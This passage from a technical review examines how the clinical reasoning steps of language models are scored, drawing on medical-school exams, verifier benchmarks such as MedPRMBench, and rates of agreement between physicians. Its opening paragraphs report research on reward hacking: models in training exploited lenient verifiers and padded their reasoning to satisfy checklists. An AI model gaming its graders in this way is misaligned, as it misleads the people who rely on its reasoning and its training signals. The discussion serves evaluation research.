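*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports experiments on this kind of gaming with formal permission rules, where a program could determine the truth exactly. Models in training exploited verifiers that approved too readily, whereas overly strict verifiers only weakened the training signal. Rewards for including the right material encouraged padding unless they also penalised wrong or unnecessary material. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, the same as FaithMed's, but the tasks were far simpler than medicine.

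Most of FaithMed's items give credit for including something, so a model may pad its reasoning to score higher. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the items while still making unsupported claims. The improvement in exam accuracy is evidence that the model is not only gaming the items, because the judge does not grade the exam answers. But the model could be reasoning better and also adding more perfunctory doubts.

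The small weight on the checklist limits the damage when some attempts are right and others wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem in mathematics, where learned step scores can reward fluent chains that end in wrong answers. It corrects those chains' scores for the judge's general bias in their favour. Neither safeguard helps much when every attempt reaches the right answer and the chains differ mainly in how they are written.

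*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* recommends measuring a judge's errors before training against it. For FaithMed, clinicians could write pairs of steps, one with a sound but plain appraisal and one with a polished appraisal of irrelevant evidence. If the judge rated the polished version higher, training would probably teach the model to write polished appraisals of irrelevant evidence.

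## Methods medical schools use to assess clinical reasoning

For decades, medical schools have graded students' reasoning separately from their final diagnoses and studied how well their grading methods work. Some methods score individual steps, while others rate a student's whole written or spoken account.

### Key-feature problems

Bordage and Page developed key-feature problems in the 1980s. Examinees earn marks only for key features, which are the critical steps in solving a particular clinical problem or the steps that examinees often get wrong.

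In an invented case, a man has severe back pain, can no longer pass urine and has lost feeling around his groin. The first key feature is to suspect pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine. The second is to order an urgent MRI scan and check how full his bladder is, and the third is to call a surgeon. A student who suspects the right problem and orders the scan, but forgets the bladder and sends the man home instead of calling a surgeon, scores 1, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.5. The student would earn no extra marks for accurate remarks about the man's blood pressure.

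Grumer, Brüstle and colleagues (2019), in *Validation and perception of a key feature problem examination in neurology*, tested an exam with 12 key feature problems and 44 key features. Students could not change an answer once they had given it, so the next question could reveal the correct one. Students who missed the diagnosis could still earn marks for managing the condition properly. In a model's reasoning chain, by contrast, an early mistake can spoil every later step.

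The 81 students averaged 56%, compared with 82% on a multiple-choice exam. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the parts of a test rank the people taking it, was only 0.53 (the maximum is 1). By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a version with 36 problems of the same quality would have an alpha of about 0.77.

Scores on the two exams had a correlation of 0.37, which Grumer and colleagues took as evidence that the exams measure different abilities. Measurement error partly explains the low correlation, because correcting for the unreliability of both exams raises it to nearly 0.6.

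### Script concordance tests

In a script concordance test, students judge how much a new finding should change the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a test or treatment. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 63-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. The student is considering a brain abscess and learns that she had dental work a month ago. The student then rates the effect of this finding on a scale from −2 (an abscess is ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (no change) to +2 (it is certain or almost certain).

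A panel of doctors takes the same test, and their answers become the scoring key. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give the usual rule:

credit for an answer = number of panellists who chose it / number who chose the most common answer

Suppose that ten panellists answer the question about the abscess:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
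| Panellists | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.5 |

A student who answers +2 gets half marks because three of the ten doctors chose that answer. The student would have got no marks if +1 were the only accepted answer. A minority answer scores lower when the panel agrees more closely. In Fournier and colleagues' example, 15 of 18 panellists choose −2 and two choose −1, so −1 scores only 0.13.

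An examinee gets full marks only by choosing the most popular answer to every question, which few experts would do. A doctor whose answers varied exactly as this panel's did would average 0.77 on the abscess question.

Fournier and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 panellists, and at least 15 for important exams. With 20 cases and 60 questions, these tests reach an alpha above 0.75. Questions on which the panel disagrees moderately are best at separating experienced from inexperienced examinees, while very wide disagreement mostly adds noise.

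Scores also rise with experience, though not by much. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students averaged 64.9. The choice of panel can change scores almost as much. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* reports 985 students' scores against each of three panels of 20. Their median was 69.1 with a panel of residents (doctors in specialist training), 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with experienced ones.

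### Scoring that rewards caution

The most serious criticism of script concordance tests is that an examinee can score well without reasoning about the cases. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reanalysed one test and found that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most real examinees. Avoiding the extreme answers, −2 and +2, also raised scores drastically. They concluded that this way of scoring "cannot be recommended".

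The panel for that test had only eight members, so Lubarsky and colleagues tried the same trick on three tests with larger panels. Average scores, in percent:

| | Radiation oncology | Neurology | General surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real examinees | 59.3 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| Answering 0 throughout | 52.2 | 53.2 | 51.7 |
| Answering at random | 35.8 | 35.9 | 42.6 |

Answering 0 to every question did worse than the average examinee on all three tests, but far better than guessing. In radiation oncology, it scored slightly higher than the medical students, who averaged 51.6%. Test writers can defeat this strategy by removing most questions whose most common answer is 0. But these questions test whether someone can recognise an irrelevant finding, which a step verifier also needs to do.

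### IDEA and Revised-IDEA

The IDEA scale rates the reasoning in a written case note. Its name stands for interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation and alternatives. Revised-IDEA awards up to four points for the summary and up to two for each other part.

A note on the scurvy patient might earn all four points for a summary that connects the operation, the diet and the bleeding gums. It might earn two more for a ranked list of diagnoses with scurvy first, and one for a thin explanation of why scurvy fits. It might earn none for alternatives because it never explains what counts against leukaemia, for a total of 7 out of 10. A note that argued just as clearly for nerve damage could get the same score, since the scale rates how well the writer presents and justifies a diagnosis.

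Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, review the evidence on both versions. Agreement between raters on the original scale was moderate, with intraclass correlations of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. The revised scale reached 0.84 in a later study. These correlations measure how consistently raters apply the scale, and they could be high even if every note contained false statements.

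### Oral and think-aloud assessment

In an oral assessment, the examiner can ask about reasoning that the student has left out. A student might say, "I first thought of a heart attack, but the pain is worse when he breathes in, so I now favour a clot in the lung." The examiner could then ask what result would change that opinion. The Assessment of Reasoning Tool gives teachers a structure for rating students' oral presentations, including how well students monitor their own thinking.

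*Assessment of Clinical Reasoning During a High Stakes Medical Student OSCE* describes a version for exams with simulated patients. Examiners score each item 2 for a clear pass, 1 for a borderline performance and 0 for a substandard one. The developers dropped the self-monitoring items because they could not assess them from a student's written note. A model's written chain presents the same difficulty. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo point out that the self-monitoring items work only if the speaker is sincerely describing doubt or a change of mind.

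In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they work, and researchers code the transcript. This collects the reasoning, but assessing it still requires a scoring method. In *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services*, a study of clinicians using new software, researchers coded 2,155 sentences by topic and by type of claim. "He sleeps four hours a night" would be a statement of fact, while "that suggests depression" would be an interpretation. A step verifier could use the same distinction, checking statements of fact against the patient's notes and interpretations against medical evidence.

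Some scoring methods depend heavily on vocabulary. The review *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning* identified 21 studies that assessed whether students' written work used key concepts and professional terms. These terms may be a useful sign that a student understands a case, but they are probably a weak sign for a language model, which can produce them fluently whether or not its reasoning is sound.

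### Revised-IDEA scores for language models

*Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024) used Revised-IDEA to compare GPT-4 with 39 physicians on 20 simulated cases. GPT-4 scored higher than both residents and attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors), but it also had more instances of incorrect reasoning, as MDedge reported in *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*. Revised-IDEA is therefore a poor substitute for checking each step of the reasoning.

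Brodeur and colleagues then gave the same 20 cases to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024). Two physicians scored its 80 responses and agreed on 79. The model got a perfect 10 on 78 of the 80, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 80 for residents.

Nearly every response received the maximum score, so the scale could hardly measure any further improvement. The large differences in scores also did not appear on a more consequential measure. o1-preview named a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss at triage, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or either group of physicians.

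The physicians' results came from the earlier study, so this was not a head-to-head trial. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the version published in *Science*, allenlimd objects that five of that version's six experiments relied on such historical comparisons.

More recent models also write well-organised reasoning for wrong or incomplete diagnoses. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in which the models had to request test results over three rounds. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%.

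A language model used an adapted Revised-IDEA scale to rate 1,008 pieces of reasoning from the 17 models whose full reasoning was visible. The average score was 8.22 out of 10, and 91% scored at least 6, a proposed threshold for high-quality reasoning. A clear argument can score well even when it draws on only part of the evidence. In the last round, the full set of 32 models requested an average of only 26% of the available information and often did not read genetic results that affect treatment.

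Reasoning scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 across the 17 models, so the phrase "decorrelated from accuracy" in the paper's abstract is an overstatement. The scale gives some indication of which models are better overall, but a much weaker indication of whether a particular chain is right. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, averaged 8.90 for reasoning and 56% for accuracy.

### Script concordance tests for language models

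In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) assembled 750 script concordance questions from ten sets and compared four models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o scored highest of the models at 63.6%, while o1-preview scored 58.5% despite its training in step-by-step reasoning. The models matched or beat students on several tests but scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

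The published version covered ten models, which chose −2 and +2 too often, as Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo describe. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, which is probably part of the explanation. But the scoring rule penalises extreme answers even when their direction is right, as Lineberry and colleagues had warned. In the abscess example, a model that answers +2 loses half a mark even though dental work does make an abscess more likely. The total score does not distinguish such exaggerations from updates in the wrong direction.

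*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapts the format to emergency patients whose evidence arrives in stages, with 787 questions on 194 cases. Two physicians answered each question, agreeing exactly about half the time, and a third physician settled their disagreements. The main score is a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. An answer one point away from the physicians' answer counts as a quarter of the maximum error, two points away as half, and so on.

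Eight models scored between 0.54 and 0.69, and GPT-5.2 did no better with extended thinking than without it. When the models also received a physician's explanation of each new finding, their scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.81. In one published case, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the correct diagnosis even though some of its earlier updates were wrong.

This score gives partial credit for being close to a single agreed answer. If that answer is +1, then 0 and +2 get the same credit. Under panel scoring, the ten doctors in the abscess example would give +2 three times as much credit as 0, a difference that is lost when disagreements are settled before scoring.

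### What carries over to checking steps

Scoring only the decisive steps should also work for models. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the most critical ones. An unweighted average of all the criteria would partly hide those failures.

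*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), by the same three researchers, draws on key-feature problems to score whether a response contains the critical steps. A response that omits one critical step can get at most 2 out of 5 for completeness, while one that omits only supporting steps can get 3. Valid alternative routes should also receive credit. The researchers have not yet tested how consistently people apply the rubric. Someone must list the critical steps for every case, which makes the method more practical for a benchmark than for a new patient.

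Key-feature exams also suggest a way to keep one mistake from affecting the marks for later steps. A tester could correct a wrong step and let the model continue, much as Grumer and colleagues revealed each answer before the next question. This would show whether the model can handle the later steps, but it would no longer test the model's original chain.

Panel credit could replace the 0 or 1 labels that most step verifiers learn from. Its advantage over the plain share of votes is that it gives the best answer 1 however divided the panel is. A verifier trained on vote shares would score the best answer to the abscess question at only 0.6, and the minimum rule would then penalise a chain for addressing a question on which doctors disagree.

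Voting is labour-intensive, since having 15 panellists answer each of *ER-Reason*'s 787 questions would require 11,805 judgements. It also suits only steps that interpret uncertain evidence, because elsewhere it can give credit for clear errors. A wrong drug dose, for example, could earn half credit if a third of the panel made the same mistake.

The design of these tests carries over to new uses better than the evidence for their validity. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, a set of recommendations for educators, warns that researchers must collect that evidence again for each new group and purpose. The choice of group changed the alpha of Grumer and colleagues' exam, which was 0.73 with three students who had stopped early and 0.53 without them, on the same questions.

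Models differ from students far more than groups of students differ from each other. Human examinees tend to avoid the extreme ratings of −2 and +2, while models overuse them, so a safeguard against cautious answering would miss the models' main bias. Key-feature exams focus on the steps students find hard, but a model may handle all of those and still invent a test result. Revised-IDEA may also favour models for a reason unrelated to reasoning, because a busy doctor may consider an alternative diagnosis without writing it down, whereas a model can easily add another paragraph.

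## Training and testing verifiers on deliberately inserted errors

Researchers can insert a mistake into a sound reasoning chain instead of collecting a model's mistakes and paying experts to find them. They know which step they changed, so no expert has to label it. Suppose a chain about the scurvy patient includes the step "gastric bypass can reduce the absorption of nutrients". A program replaces it with "gastric bypass does not affect the absorption of nutrients", labels that step 0 and leaves the others at 1. This method doesn't need an answer key. It can also produce errors that leave the final answer unchanged, such as the wrong antibiotic dose that rollout labels miss.

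Labels made by inserting errors are reliable only if the original chain was correct and the edit actually introduced an error. A verifier trained on these labels may also learn to recognise inserted errors but not the ones that models make on their own.

### A verifier for clinical notes

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, used inserted errors for a task that has no single right answer. A language model turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a note, and their verifier checks the part that contains the doctor's assessment and plan. They divided this part into steps as follows:

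- The description of each medical problem is a step, and so is every sentence under it.
- After each problem comes an extra step for whether its entry is complete.
- The note ends with one step for its overall completeness and one for its overall quality.

The completeness steps are meant to stop the verifier from favouring short notes. They also let it record omissions, which an ordinary reasoning chain has no place for.

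Clinical experts who had reviewed model-written notes named three common kinds of error. A factual inaccuracy changes a detail of the conversation, such as replacing "left" with "right". A hallucination adds something that nobody mentioned, and an unhelpful sentence is too vague to act on. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote errors of each kind, and a program swapped them into the notes at random. The program also deleted sentences or whole problems to create a fourth kind, incompleteness. This produced 9,680 corrupted notes, with an average of 4.8 errors each, from 1,272 conversations.

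Wang and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrase some of the remaining correct sentences. An older Gemini model had written the original notes, so without the paraphrases the verifier could have learned to reject anything in the newer model's style.

In one published example, a patient has neck pain after a car accident. The verifier scored a follow-up visit in a month instead of a week at 0.007, and a referral to a neurologist that nobody had discussed at 0.03. The plan left out an MRI scan, and the verifier scored the completeness step for the neck problem at 0.11.

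The verifier's reported accuracy of 98.8% comes from a test on 80 conversations. For each conversation, it scored a clean note and several corrupted versions, and it ranked the clean note first in 79 cases. This test is easy because, if a corrupted note contains about five errors, detecting one or two will usually lower its score enough. The verifier could also give many correct sentences low scores and still pass, as long as it scored the corrupted notes even lower. The 98.8% therefore doesn't measure how many errors the verifier catches or how often it flags correct sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 75 of the 80 right without special training.

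A second test used unaltered model-written notes. The verifier had to pick which of three notes physicians preferred, and it succeeded in 45 of 80 cases (56.2%), compared with 40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about 27 for random choice. Wang and colleagues reported the version of the verifier that did best on this test, so the figure is probably a little high. Preference also depends on more than errors, since physicians from other specialties often disagreed with the internists about how long a note should be and whom it should address.

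Some evidence suggests that skill at detecting inserted errors carries over to real notes. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the verifier. Both matched physicians' preferences 45.0% of the time, but one picked out the clean note 96.2% of the time and the other 86.2%. Each version chose the best of 2,000 model-written notes for each of 40 conversations. Physicians who did not know which version had chosen which note preferred the choices of the version that was better at detecting inserted errors.

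### How MedPRMBench creates its errors

*MedPRMBench* applies the same idea to medical questions on a larger scale. In its October 2026 version, the researchers built the data in six stages:

1. **Questions.** They started with about 226,000 questions from seven collections. GPT-4o-mini answered each one eight times, and they kept those it got right at most half the time.
2. **Sound chains.** One collection, MedCaseReasoning, comes with reasoning written by experts. For the other six, three language models took turns writing a chain until one reached the right answer, with a limit of five attempts.
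3. **Blueprints.** A program turned each model-written chain into a trimmed graph of triplets, much as in MedCEG. A chain about a dislocated shoulder yielded 36 triplets, of which 10 survived the vote among three models. The blueprint also records which steps could harm a patient if wrong and which ones later steps depend on.
4. **Insertion.** A program chose one to three suitable error types for each chain. A language model then rewrote the chain, guided by a definition of the error and two worked examples. The blueprint helped to decide where the error went.
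5. **Text comparison.** A program aligned the old and new chains and listed every step that had changed. This list replaced the model's own report, because a model may report a change it did not make or make one it does not report.
6. **Review.** One physician checked the original chain and the error labels, and a second checked the first one's work. In all, 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals took part.

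The test set has 6,500 questions and 113,910 step labels. Each question has a sound reasoning chain and a corrupted one. Another 6,870 questions are for training.

The text comparison finds changed steps, which are not always wrong. If the model rewords a sound sentence while inserting an error elsewhere, the program marks the reworded sentence as an error until a physician corrects the label. The program also initially labels an unchanged step "correct", even if that step now depends on a false step.

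Physicians found errors in 12.2% of the starting chains (17.7% of those written by experts and 5.3% of those written by models), so the chains were less sound than the method assumes. Three language models voted on the physicians' changes, and the researchers dropped the 1,600 of 14,981 cases in which the vote went against the physician. The physicians were surely wrong in some of these cases, since two who independently labelled the same steps agreed on only 85% of them. But the vote also removes cases in which a physician noticed something the models missed, and those would be among the hardest for a model to check.

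### What PRMScore measures

The benchmark's main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps:

F1 (wrong) = 2 × errors caught / (2 × errors caught + errors missed + false alarms)

F1 (correct) = 2 × correct steps accepted / (2 × correct steps accepted + errors missed + false alarms)

PRMScore = (F1 (wrong) + F1 (correct)) / 2

The researchers calculate it on the corrupted chains only. They prompted 20 general and medical language models to label each step, and also tested the released version of Med-PRM and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained on their own data. A selection of the results, in percent:

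| | PRMScore | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained on the benchmark's data | 86.6 | 75.7 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4, best of the prompted models | 75.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5 | 69.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 57.9 | 39.9 | 75.8 |
| Med-PRM | 56.1 | 83.8 | 39.9 |
| Meditron3-8B | 46.8 | 9.7 | 96.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 39.0 | 85.7 | 15.9 |
| A verifier that approves every step | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |

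QwQ-32B catches more wrong steps than any other model in the table, but it rejects about 85% of all steps. In 1,000 steps from the corrupted chains, about 374 would be wrong. QwQ-32B would catch about 320 of those and raise false alarms on about 526 of the 626 correct steps. Its F1 is 52.5% on wrong steps and 25.5% on correct ones, for an average of 39.0%. A verifier that approves every step scores almost the same. Neither would be useful to a doctor, because QwQ-32B flags most correct steps and the other verifier catches no errors.

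Med-PRM and HuatuoGPT-o1 also have similar scores but opposite tendencies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Med-PRM, which was trained to judge steps alongside retrieved documents but apparently had none here.

The trained Qwen3-8B raised a false alarm in 2.0% of sound chains. A 4-billion-parameter version had nearly the same PRMScore (86.4) but raised a false alarm in 6.0% of sound chains. The larger model flagged the first error in 92.3% of corrupted chains, which implies it caught only about 69% of the errors after the first.

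The trained model outperformed GPT-5.4 partly because it had been trained on thousands of examples of what the researchers count as an error. The prompt for general models asks them to reject a step that contains "a clear medical or logical error". The benchmark also counts a true but unnecessary step as wrong, which a model following the prompt might reasonably accept. GPT-5.4 caught only 60% of the errors on chains with such steps.

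### Which errors the trained verifier misses

The 14 error types adapt and extend those of an earlier mathematics benchmark. The table gives the trained Qwen3-8B's error recall for each:

| Inserted error | Error recall |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation, unit or dose adjustment | 97.5% |
| Claim that only one of several accepted options is valid | 96.8% |
| Conclusion drawn from a distracting detail | 95.5% |
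| Unnecessary test or step | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | 91.5% |
| Invented patient information | 86.4% |
| Confident contradiction of the case facts | 86.3% |
| Too few alternative diagnoses | 84.9% |
| Knowledge applied to the wrong kind of patient | 81.0% |
| Faulty reasoning about timing | 73.6% |
| Contradiction between steps | 71.3% |
| Neglected safety risk | 68.8% |
| Claim that conflicts with medical evidence | 67.2% |
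| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

The verifier does worst when a necessary check is missing. In one example from the insertion instructions, a woman needs a CT scan with contrast dye, which can harm the kidneys, and her last kidney test was three months ago. The sound chain includes a repeat test and a question about earlier reactions to contrast. The corrupted chain omits both, states that she has no known allergies and that the contrast is safe, and proceeds to the scan. Every fact in that step may be true, so the verifier has to identify what should have come before it.

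Verifiers catch more errors of a given type when they are trained on more examples of it. The researchers trained one model without any of the chains that contained neglected safety risks, and another on an equally large set that kept most of them. Keeping these chains raised recall for safety errors by 20.2 points, but PRMScore by only 0.6. For missing prerequisites, recall rose by 7.4 points and PRMScore did not change. Both gains in recall came with slightly more false alarms on sound chains.

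Physician review had a similarly modest effect on PRMScore and a larger one on the errors behind it. Averages over three training runs, in percent:

| Training labels | PRMScore | Error recall | Sound chains with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With physician review | 86.5 | 76.7 | 2.1 |
| Without physician review | 84.8 | 70.1 | 5.6 |

Physicians also reviewed the test labels, so part of the gain may come from learning the reviewers' conventions.

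Without training on mathematical steps, the medical verifier ranked fourth of ten process reward models on each of two mathematics benchmarks. The best mathematical verifier that the researchers could test reliably on the medical chains caught only 31.7% of the errors.

### Whether inserted errors resemble natural ones

Some of the benchmark's published examples contain mistakes that current models are unlikely to make. In one, a chain about a jaw lesion converts 3.5 mm to 3.5 cm right after stating that 10 mm is 1 cm. In another, the inserted step recommends monitoring a boy's brain activity but adds that this would not materially change the list of diagnoses for the mass in his brain. A verifier could catch that step from its wording alone, because the wording indicates that the test is unnecessary.

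The labels in these examples are not always convincing either. One example marks as an error the reasonable argument that amyloid angiopathy, a disease of the brain's blood vessels, is doubtful in a 52-year-old patient because it usually appears after 60. In the chain about the boy, the insertion also changed a suspected tuberculosis lesion to a parasitic infection, although the evidence is still a positive tuberculosis test. The printed example does not mark this as an error. In a third example, two of the four steps in the supposedly sound chain read "Standard processing applied."

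*MedPRMBench* tests how well a step's wording alone reveals whether the step is wrong. It trains a simple classifier on word frequencies and shows it single steps without the question or the rest of the chain, with wrong and correct steps matched for length, position and source. Given one of each, the classifier rates the wrong step as more likely to be wrong about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A verifier can therefore score well above chance without any medical reasoning. This does not prove that the inserted errors are artificial, because real errors can have telltale wording too.

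Another test replaced each question with an unrelated one and left the chains unchanged. The trained verifier gave the same verdict on about 97% of steps. If it had been comparing each step with the patient's details, it should have rejected many steps in the sound chains, which now described a different patient. Even among steps that were wrong because they applied knowledge to the wrong kind of patient, 96.6% of verdicts stayed the same. The verifier seems to judge mostly whether a chain is believable by itself, so it would probably struggle to catch the error in a step that starts a pregnant woman on lisinopril.

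The trained verifier caught 81.3% of the errors inserted into expert-written chains and 69.1% of those in model-written chains. The researchers take this as evidence that it is not simply recognising corrupted model text. But a sentence inserted by a model may also be easier to detect in an expert's reasoning because its style differs, which would produce the same gap. Several models without this training show a similar gap, so the verifier is unlikely to have learned to use style only from this benchmark.

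Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of inserted and natural errors, using arithmetic and Sudoku. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, they trained small models on chains in which each inserted error was followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They tested whether the models noticed inserted errors and errors that the same base model had made naturally. One model recognized 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones on Sudoku, and another recognized 83% and 20% on multiplication. In the best result, recognition fell from 100% to 78%.

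The inserted errors were of the right kind. On multiplication, the program that generated them could reproduce more than 95% of the natural errors exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that an error's context matters. A natural error probably occurs where the model already assigns the wrong step a high probability, which makes it hard for the same model to reject, while a program inserts errors at random places. A separate verifier might not miss the same errors, so the drop could be smaller in medicine.

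*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) reports a better result. Its method was developed mainly on corrupted chains. In chains that a model had written normally for two simple reasoning tasks, the method labelled 92% and 86% of steps correctly, but it labelled every step correctly in only 50% and 59% of the chains. The method had access to the right answers, and GPT-4.1 supplied the reference labels.

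The mix of inserted errors matters as well as their form. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for help. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) also found that, for all six models it tested, the average harm score was higher for omissions than for harmful advice.

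Inserted errors mostly add or change something. Incompleteness makes up about a quarter of the errors in the corrupted clinical notes. In the *MedPRMBench* test set, the three types that mainly concern omissions (missing prerequisites, neglected safety risks and too few alternative diagnoses) account for about 18% of the error labels. The counts are not directly comparable, because one omitted action in a piece of advice may affect several steps of a chain or none. But if real errors are mostly omissions, an average over this test set will overstate how many real errors the verifier catches. The researchers recommend having physicians label naturally occurring model errors, so that the verifier's recall on them can be compared with its recall on inserted errors.

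## How closely automated verifiers agree with physicians

Researchers cannot measure a verifier's recall on natural errors until physicians decide which steps are wrong, and physicians do not always agree. If two physicians give the same verdict on 85% of steps, a verifier that matches one of them on 85% agrees with that physician about as often as the other physician does. A verifier that matched a physician on 99% of steps would probably have learned that physician's personal tendencies as well as medical knowledge.

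### Percent agreement, kappa and correlation

Percent agreement is the share of steps on which two raters give the same verdict. When errors are rare, even a verifier that approves every step scores well on it.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each still rejected the same share of steps but chose them at random. A verifier that approves every step gets a kappa of 0.

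For 1,000 of the corrupted chains in *MedPRMBench*, two physicians separately marked the wrong steps. They agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

(0.847 − 0.691) / (1 − 0.691) = 0.505

Random marking would therefore have produced agreement on about half the steps. The physicians agreed 34 percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 50. Under a common convention from Landis and Koch, a kappa above 0.61 counts as "substantial", though the cut-off is arbitrary.

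Pearson correlation suits scores that are not simply right or wrong. It measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here *x* is the expert's score for a chain, *y* is the verifier's, and the barred letters are averages. Correlation doesn't measure whether one rater is more lenient than the other. If an expert scores three chains 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a verifier scores them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the verifier gives 0.7 to a chain the expert scored 0.2. When both raters use only 0 and 1 and fail the same share of steps, Pearson correlation equals kappa.

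### How far physicians agree with each other

Two other studies show how much agreement varies with the question. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) is a benchmark of 211 neuroradiology cases in which a model starts with the patient's history and requests scans one at a time. Physicians labelled each imaging step as essential, optional or unnecessary, and rated how difficult and rare each case was.

In the other, older study, *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) had physicians check GPT-4V's explanations for 207 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The example of the two skin lesions that GPT-4V failed to connect comes from this study. The model is long out of date, but the physicians' disagreements are still informative. For 34 internal medicine cases, a second physician also rated each part of the explanation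 as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

| | What physicians judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MedPRMBench* | Whether a step is wrong | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| Jin and colleagues | Reasoning | not given | 0.70 |
| | Recall of medical knowledge | not given | 0.56 |
| | Description of the image | not given | 0.47 |
| *DDx-TRACE* | Importance of an imaging step | 75.2% | 0.36 |
| | Difficulty of the case | 61.3% | 0.27 |
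| | Rarity of the case | 67.3% | 0.19 |

With only 34 cases, the differences between Jin and colleagues' three kappas could be due to chance. Their physicians could also see the journal's official answer and explanation, which probably raised agreement.

The last two rows show why percent agreement can mislead. Physicians agreed more often about rarity than about difficulty, yet the kappa for rarity is lower. About 91% of the cases the researchers kept are rare or extremely rare, so two physicians would often agree even if they rated cases without reading them.

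### Whether a step is wrong and whether it matters

Most disagreements between physicians in *DDx-TRACE* were about whether a step was essential or optional. Suppose a patient has a ring-shaped lesion in the brain. One radiologist calls a diffusion scan essential because it helps distinguish an abscess from a tumour, while another calls it optional because the patient has no fever. Both think the scan is reasonable, but no textbook defines the exact boundary between essential and optional. A physician can often decide that a step is wrong by comparing it with a fact, but deciding that it matters requires imagining what would have happened without it and judging how much risk is acceptable.

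These disagreements affect models' scores. The benchmark measures, among other things, the share of essential studies that a model requests. If one physician calls three studies essential and another calls only two of them essential, a model that requests only those two studies scores 67% by the first physician's labels and 100% by the second's. Senior physicians had to settle disagreements in 182 of the 211 cases. The researchers excluded 20 cases from their experiments because contradictions remained after that review, so the remaining labels make expert opinion look more certain than it is.

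The change of question only partly explains the drop in kappa from 0.69 to 0.36. *MedPRMBench* asked about errors that a model had deliberately inserted, and it offered two labels where *DDx-TRACE* offered three. Unweighted kappa also counts near misses as full disagreements, so a weighted kappa would probably be higher.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a model to support its medical claims with evidence, is a counterexample. Three physicians rated 200 answers from 1 to 5, and they agreed most on safety, which is a question about what matters. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81 for whether following the advice could cause harm, 0.78 for clinical accuracy and 0.72 for use of evidence. The physicians had first practised together on 20 examples, and they were rating whole answers, where a dangerous recommendation is easier to recognise than the importance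 of one scan.

*MedPRMBench* avoids the disagreement by using a formula to grade the severity of its errors. The formula uses the share of steps affected and how critical the changed step is to safety, and it puts 97% of the corrupted test chains in the top two of four levels. The researchers state that these grades are not physicians' ratings of harm. Catching every "critical" error would therefore not show that a verifier agrees with physicians about which errors matter.

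### Med-PRM's labels on six questions

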